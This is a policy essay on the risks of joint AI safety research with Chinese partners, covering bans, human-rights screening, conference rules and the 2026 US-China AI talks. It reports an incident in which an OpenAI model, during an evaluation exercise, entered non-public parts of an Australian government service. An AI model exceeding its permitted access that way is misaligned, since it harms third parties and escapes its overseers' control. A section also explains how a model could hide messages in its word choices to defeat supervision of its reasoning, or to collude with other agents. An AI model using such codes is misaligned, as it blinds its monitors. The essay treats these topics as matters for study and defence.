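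Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know. The danger here is political, because a country may push for a standard that favors its own companies.

The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. Software that runs evaluations reveals little, but anyone with access to a large computing cluster could use it for other purposes. The risk of evaluations likewise depends on what they test. Testing whether models can attack a power grid might require secret information, while testing whether they produce biased answers does not.

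This scheme is useful because it assesses the work itself, which the lists do not. Its weakness is that it covers harm between states but not harm to people within them. The table applies Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning to particular topics, but the ratings and the whole human-rights column are separate judgements.

| Topic | Security risk | Human-rights risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how much computing power a training run used | Low, if inspectors see little else | Low |
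| Defining and reporting AI incidents | Low | Low, if reports leave out names |
| Software for running tests | Low | Low |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Low | Moderate, since the partners must agree on what is false |
| Marking AI-generated text and video | Low | Moderate, and high if the mark identifies the user |
| Systems that supervise AI agents | Moderate | Moderate, if someone could turn them on employees |
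| Tests for weapons and hacking abilities | High | Low, if they exclude political subjects |
| New ways to draw out dangerous abilities | High | Low |

The row on marking AI-generated content shows why both columns are needed. Bucknall and colleagues place it under verification, one of their two easier areas. Labeling a video as AI-generated helps viewers and threatens nobody, but a label that also records the account that made the video would help police find the author of a satire. The partners can avoid that by designing a label that cannot store a user's identity.

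The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that an international group of scientists published in May 2025, takes a similar view to Bucknall and colleagues. It identifies areas of mutual interest in which competitors still gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share information about crashes. It sets out priorities but doesn't address whether a university should sign a particular agreement.

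### Hidden messages in model output

A language model can often choose between two words that work equally well, such as "big" and "large". If a sender and receiver agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, each choice carries one hidden digit, and a reader would notice nothing odd. With one such choice every 20 words, a 2,000-word answer carries 100 digits, enough for a 12-letter message at the usual eight digits per letter.

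AI safety researchers study this because developers often supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. If the model could hide its real plans in its choice of words, that supervision would fail. Two AI agents might also use hidden messages to work together against their instructions.

Steganography is also useful to spies. MI5's alert named it as one topic of the CGTRI-funded projects, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported. MI5 objected to the funder and its purpose, and did not say that all research on steganography helps Chinese intelligence. But MI5 has now told anyone who works on it with a Chinese partner that the Ministry of State Security wants it, which makes failing to ask who is paying harder to excuse.

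Research on finding hidden messages, like research on hiding them, poses both a security risk and a human-rights risk. A spy can use a good detector to test messages until one gets through, and a censor can use it to find people who hide forbidden news in ordinary posts. Both risks are probably smaller than those of a ready-made tool for hiding messages.

A joint project could reasonably measure whether existing models hide information in their reasoning without being asked to, and whether rewording the reasoning removes that information. Rewording is a useful defence because it replaces the words that carry the code, without anyone having to find the code. The partners would work only on a model's own reasoning, with simple codes like the one above, and would publish everything.

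The partners should not jointly build a system for sending long messages that nobody can detect. If the foreign team needs such a system to test its defences, it should build it at home and report only how well the defences worked. In Britain, the team should also consult RCAT before it starts, even if the partner's published papers show no suspicious funder, because officials may know of other funders like CGTRI.

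### Filters for harmful requests

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks a user's request before the main model answers it. Researchers train it on thousands of examples that people have marked "allow" or "block". To block requests for nerve-agent recipes, people mark examples of those requests "block". If they marked questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre instead, the same program would learn to block those questions.

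Chinese companies have to do something close to this. Rules that came into force in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion of state power. A national standard for these services includes a test with at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, covering political subjects as well as crime and discrimination. The model should refuse at least 95% of these questions, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer.

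Safety research could help a censor most with the second figure. A filter that blocks every mention of Tiananmen also blocks tourists who ask for the opening hours of the square's museum. A more precise filter answers the tourists and blocks only forbidden questions, so fewer people notice the censorship. Safety researchers want the same precision for chemistry, because a filter that refuses to discuss household bleach is useless to a school. They also want filters that people can't evade by rephrasing a request, which is how Chinese users often evade censorship.

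An ordinary security check would miss all of this because the work has no military purpose, the partner may not be on any list, and the results will be public. In a human-rights assessment, the team would have to ask whose requests the partner blocks and whether it reports anyone to the police.

How the rules apply depends on what the foreign team adds. Chinese companies already run effective political filters, so a published paper on a small improvement probably changes little. If the team tuned the partner's own filter, or saw the political examples and helped make them more accurate, it would be much more involved and, under the UN principles, would be contributing to the censorship. A university that only discovered afterwards that its partner had reused the shared code for censorship would be linked to the harm, and should press the partner to stop.

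A set of examples on a narrow subject, such as making explosives, is the safest thing to share, because it contains little that would help a filter block political content. General training methods are far easier to adapt to that purpose. A team that wants to share them could require its partners to test the filter on 200 ordinary political questions, in Chinese and English, and publish how many it blocks. A refusal would be informative, but a partner that agrees might still run a different filter in its products, so the results would apply only to the joint system.

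A developer may need its filters to record who sent each blocked request, to catch someone who repeatedly rewords a request for help with a weapon. A joint project doesn't need these records, and no foreign team should help a Chinese partner link blocked requests to named users.

### Publishing at a conference

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so the partners also need one that will accept their paper. In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest, announced that it would not take papers from organisations on US sanctions lists. Caixin Global (2026) reported that two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, responded by declining senior roles at the conference. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of politicising academic affairs.

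The organisers apologised on 27 March and changed the policy, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported. The current version, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" and people or institutions that the organisers reasonably believe represent them or are affiliated with them. Specially Designated Nationals are people and organisations whose assets the US Treasury freezes and with whom Americans may not do business. NeurIPS treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that it may not provide to them. A Treasury office keeps the list, although the policy attributes it to the State Department.

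This group is much smaller than the full set of bodies on American lists. A place on the Entity List or the Section 1286 list doesn't make an institution a Specially Designated National, so authors from BAAI, Zhipu or Shanghai Jiao Tong can submit papers unless the Treasury has separately designated their employer. The engineering society IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers and reversed the decision within a week. Other conferences under American jurisdiction have to obey the same sanctions law but may interpret it differently, so the partners should read the policy for the year they submit.

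NeurIPS checks that it meets its own obligations under sanctions law, but it doesn't check the conditions of each author's grant. An American with Pentagon funding could comply with the conference's policy and still lose the grant for presenting a paper on the shared test with a colleague from Shanghai Jiao Tong.

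## Should AI safety research be exempt?

Because the rules treat AI safety like any other AI research, a ban meant to keep knowledge from the Chinese military can also stop a project meant to prevent accidents. A government could let safety projects include listed partners. It could also exempt safety projects from partner screening altogether, but then nobody would notice a police contract or a funder like CGTRI, so only the narrower exemption is worth considering.

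Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, make much of the technical case for cooperation, but they propose adding to the existing checks, not lifting them. They point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology, and they suggest questions specific to AI safety. The case for lifting a ban depends on four claims:

1. An accident with advanced AI would harm people everywhere.
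2. Each side gains when the other side's systems are safer.
3. The partners can publish the useful work, so nobody gains a secret.
4. Blanket bans stop that work.

### A shared danger

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". An incident in June 2026 gives some idea of how an accident could cross a border. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The harm seems to have been small, but it affected a country that had no part in the exercise.

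Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, accepts that some risks are shared but puts the race with China first. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this view, a project that slightly reduces the risk of an accident is not worth doing if it also helps China catch up.

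Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes the two countries can improve safety without settling their rivalry. At a Brookings event in October, he suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control and on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both countries need such tests, whichever is ahead. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an account of the event in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes his hope for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition.

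The claim of a shared danger also doesn't account for people who have more to fear from AI that works as intended than from AI that malfunctions. Suppose two laboratories develop a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably. The method could keep a company's agent from deleting customer files, but also keep an AI agent used by the police from refusing to list everyone who attends a mosque. The Human Rights Foundation's warning about joint research with state-backed laboratories applies to this method too.

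Supporters of an exemption can fairly reply that lifting a security ban need not lift the human-rights check. But many universities don't require a human-rights check for informal projects between academics, so a funder that granted the exemption would have to require one.

### Gains from a rival's safety

The best precedent for helping a rival comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation but don't make a warhead more destructive, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

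AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the systems they make safe. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers can use it to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes a model better at following instructions and therefore more useful.

A safer system can lead to more accidents if people use it more. Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. It can expect two accidents a year. A new method halves the chance to 1%, and the company now trusts its agents enough to run 300. It can then expect three accidents a year. A rival's better safety methods therefore benefit everyone only if they reduce the risk per agent by a larger factor than they increase use.

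A published method may advance AI everywhere without doing much to help a rival catch up. How much it helps also depends on what the rival can already do. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. A country that close could probably develop many safety methods without help. Bessent could answer that a country with a small lead shouldn't give any of it away. Benchmark scores also don't cover unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger.

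This objection applies strongly to sharing new training methods but only weakly to sharing a definition of an AI incident, which does not make any model more capable. It is therefore a reason to limit an exemption to particular kinds of work rather than refuse one for the whole field.

### Publication and the partner's state

The 1985 directive on fundamental research supports the claim about publication because, as Wagner and Simon point out, it says the government should classify research where national security requires control. If a safety paper is fit for anyone to read, it is hard to see why researchers should need permission to write it with a co-author in Shanghai.

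But the Chinese partner will have more than the paper, such as unpublished data, early code and colleagues' emails. Chinese law can require the partner to help the intelligence services, so even an honest professor in Shanghai can't guarantee that this material will stay within the project. The state may also prevent the professor from publishing a result that embarrasses a Chinese company.

The foreign team can largely solve the first problem by giving the partner only material it would be willing to put online the same day, so that the partner has nothing secret to hand over. To deal with the second, each team should have the right to publish its own results alone. These precautions prevent the teams from sharing hazardous questions or an unreleased model, which are sometimes what they most need to study together. They also don't stop the police from using a published method.

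### Do the bans stop the work?

Exempting AI safety research would currently change little outside Pentagon-funded research, because the Pentagon's ban on working with listed universities appears to be the only such ban in force. An exemption would matter far more if the White House budget office adopted its proposal, which would cover every institution in China.

Fear of the rules may stop more projects than the rules themselves. Wagner and Simon complain that researchers have to guess what is acceptable, and that "guessing incorrectly can carry severe consequences". A written exemption would help a cautious university approve a project that was already lawful.

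An exemption would also give people a reason to describe other work as safety research. A team that designs software for groups of military drones could call its project "safe coordination of autonomous agents". The problem is worse in Chinese, where the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A laboratory for AI *anquan* might study accidents, hacking or the control of political content.

Funders could guard against this by reading the research plan instead of the title. That would catch the drone project, but it would also turn the exemption into a case-by-case review, with the delays the exemption was supposed to avoid.

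### Between a ban and an exemption

Governments and universities have several other options. Some need new rules, but researchers could use most of them now.

| Option | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves | What allows it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case waivers | A dangerous project passes because of its title | Delay, and worthwhile projects that nobody submits | The Pentagon can waive its ban for a single project |
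| A list of approved topics | Researchers avoid harmless subjects out of fear | An unsuitable partner works on an approved topic | No official list, though exemptions for open research cover some topics |
| Private funding | Public money supports a military laboratory | The partner can learn just as much | Most American funding bans cover only the funder's own money |
| Parallel work | The partner gets unpublished data, code or training | Someone misuses the published results | Export rules exempt public information |
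| Multilateral venues | One government or partner controls the work | Governments bargain over the findings | Export exemptions, if the work uses public material |
| Unofficial dialogues | The partner gets access to a laboratory | A participant says too much or reports to a government | Export exemptions, if the talks stay with public material |
| Government channels | Academics decide alone what is safe to tell a rival | Politics interrupts the exchange | Governments' own authority |

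#### Waivers and approved topics

A waiver from a ban lets an official consider the partner, the method and the material together. The Pentagon can already grant one, and the pending SIRA Act would give other agencies a similar power. British and Dutch universities face no such ban, so they don't need waivers.

Officials who grant waivers need to understand both AI and Chinese institutions, and they need to decide quickly. If a team waits six months for permission to test a new model, the developer may have already replaced that model. Waivers are therefore better suited to long projects, such as developing a way to check how much computing power a company has used.

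An approved list would be faster, but AI fits badly into existing schemes. Wagner and Simon propose that a fully open field should meet most or all of several conditions, such as addressing a problem that no country can solve alone, having only distant applications, and producing results that quickly become public. AI safety often meets the first and last of these, but its applications can be immediate. Their closed category also draws on government lists that cover all of AI. Until November 2025, the Pentagon's list of critical technologies even included "trusted AI and autonomy", and the shorter list that replaced it includes "applied artificial intelligence".

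A useful list of exemptions would therefore have to name narrow tasks, such as writing a common definition of an AI incident, and leave out broad labels such as "alignment" or "robustness". It should also exclude work with weapons laboratories and police institutes, since they could take part even in projects on harmless topics.

#### Private money and parallel work

Private funding solves a legal problem for an American who wants to work with Fudan, but it does little for security because the partner learns the same things whoever pays. A small foundation may also have nobody who can read a Chinese funding acknowledgement, so the project could get less scrutiny than it would under a federal grant. The White House budget office's proposal could prevent many Americans from using private funding this way because, as Koizumi describes it, it would restrict federally funded researchers and not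 just their federally funded projects.

Parallel work, in which the teams exchange only what they publish, removes the risks that come from months of close contact. The teams can still check each other's results to some extent by testing the same downloadable model with the same published software. If one reports that the model fails 10% of the safety questions and the other reports 30%, at least one has probably made a mistake or changed the test. This check doesn't work for a company's unreleased model, because the other team can't obtain it.

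Parallel work is the best choice for most of the easier safety topics because it removes a lot of risk and already complies with the rules in all three countries. The teams' publications still need a human-rights check. Waivers make more sense for the few projects that can't succeed unless the partners share unpublished material.

#### Meetings and institutions

Multilateral venues can bring scientists together without making any two of them close partners. Bucknall and colleagues cite the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, which involved the EU, the UN and 30 countries, including the United States and China. It reviewed existing research, so contributors had little reason to exchange secrets. An American contributor with a Pentagon grant would still be wise to ask whether the grant could pay for work on a report with a researcher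 from Fudan University.

Governments can learn what scientists know from a scientific review, but a review can't replace an experiment. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments may try to turn a review to their own advantage. Joint testing goes further than a review, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China when it began in 2024, has run a pilot exercise with software from Britain and Singapore.

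Unofficial dialogues have a more modest purpose. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, participants suggested research on verification, one of the easier topics to share. They made the suggestion without revealing any government's secrets, but they can't commit their governments to anything.

These meetings raise fewer legal questions than joint research, but they do raise some. An American researcher with Pentagon funding should not use that grant for any event with Tsinghua's listed security centre, and a British academic who accepts a paid trip should find out who is ultimately paying.

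Government channels avoid some of these problems because officials can decide for themselves what to disclose. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doesn't think officials should start with arms control. At the Brookings event, he said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations (China Daily). He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

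### The US–China talks of 2026

The first AI dialogue between the United States and China under the Trump administration followed a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two countries held an earlier round in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

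Zhang (2026) reports in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* that the new talks began alongside trade negotiations. During Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House used almost the same words, but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit nevertheless ended without a formal AI agreement.

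Bessent outlined a more technical agenda for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and to discuss how to keep humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary didn't include those subjects, according to EconoTimes. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

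On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The military agreement could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it doesn't address what scientists may study together. The same week, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips (AsiaOne).

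#### What researchers gain

The announced terms don't fund joint research, name institutions that may take part or approve any topics. Existing funding bans, export licence requirements and visa rules still apply. An American professor with a Pentagon grant who wanted to test models with a group at Fudan would still need a Pentagon waiver, despite the new dialogue. British and Dutch researchers gain even less, because their governments aren't parties to the talks.

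The talks could still help indirectly. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official approval "from the top in China" makes people in the Chinese system more willing to engage (China Daily). A scientist at Tsinghua might get permission more easily for a meeting on model testing. The talks would not give an American scientist comparable protection against scrutiny by a grant officer or a congressional committee.

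If the governments exchange testing practices, they will need methods that both can understand. Researchers could supply these through open papers and software without privately sharing anything with a listed partner, and officials could use the published material in their talks.

Researchers have an even clearer task with the incident channel. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents the countries should report or what should happen after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the OpenAI model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead of an Australian health service's, there would have been no public rule on whether Washington should warn Beijing.

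Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of incidents that are already public. Scientists from both countries could use these incidents to draft a common definition, which their governments could adopt or ignore. Each team would publish its own version and respond to the other's. The work would require no secret data and would fit the existing exemptions for public information.

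Before the November talks, Chan hoped for a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. AsiaOne's report of the Shenzhen summit mentions neither a timetable for further AI talks nor a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as their unfinished business.
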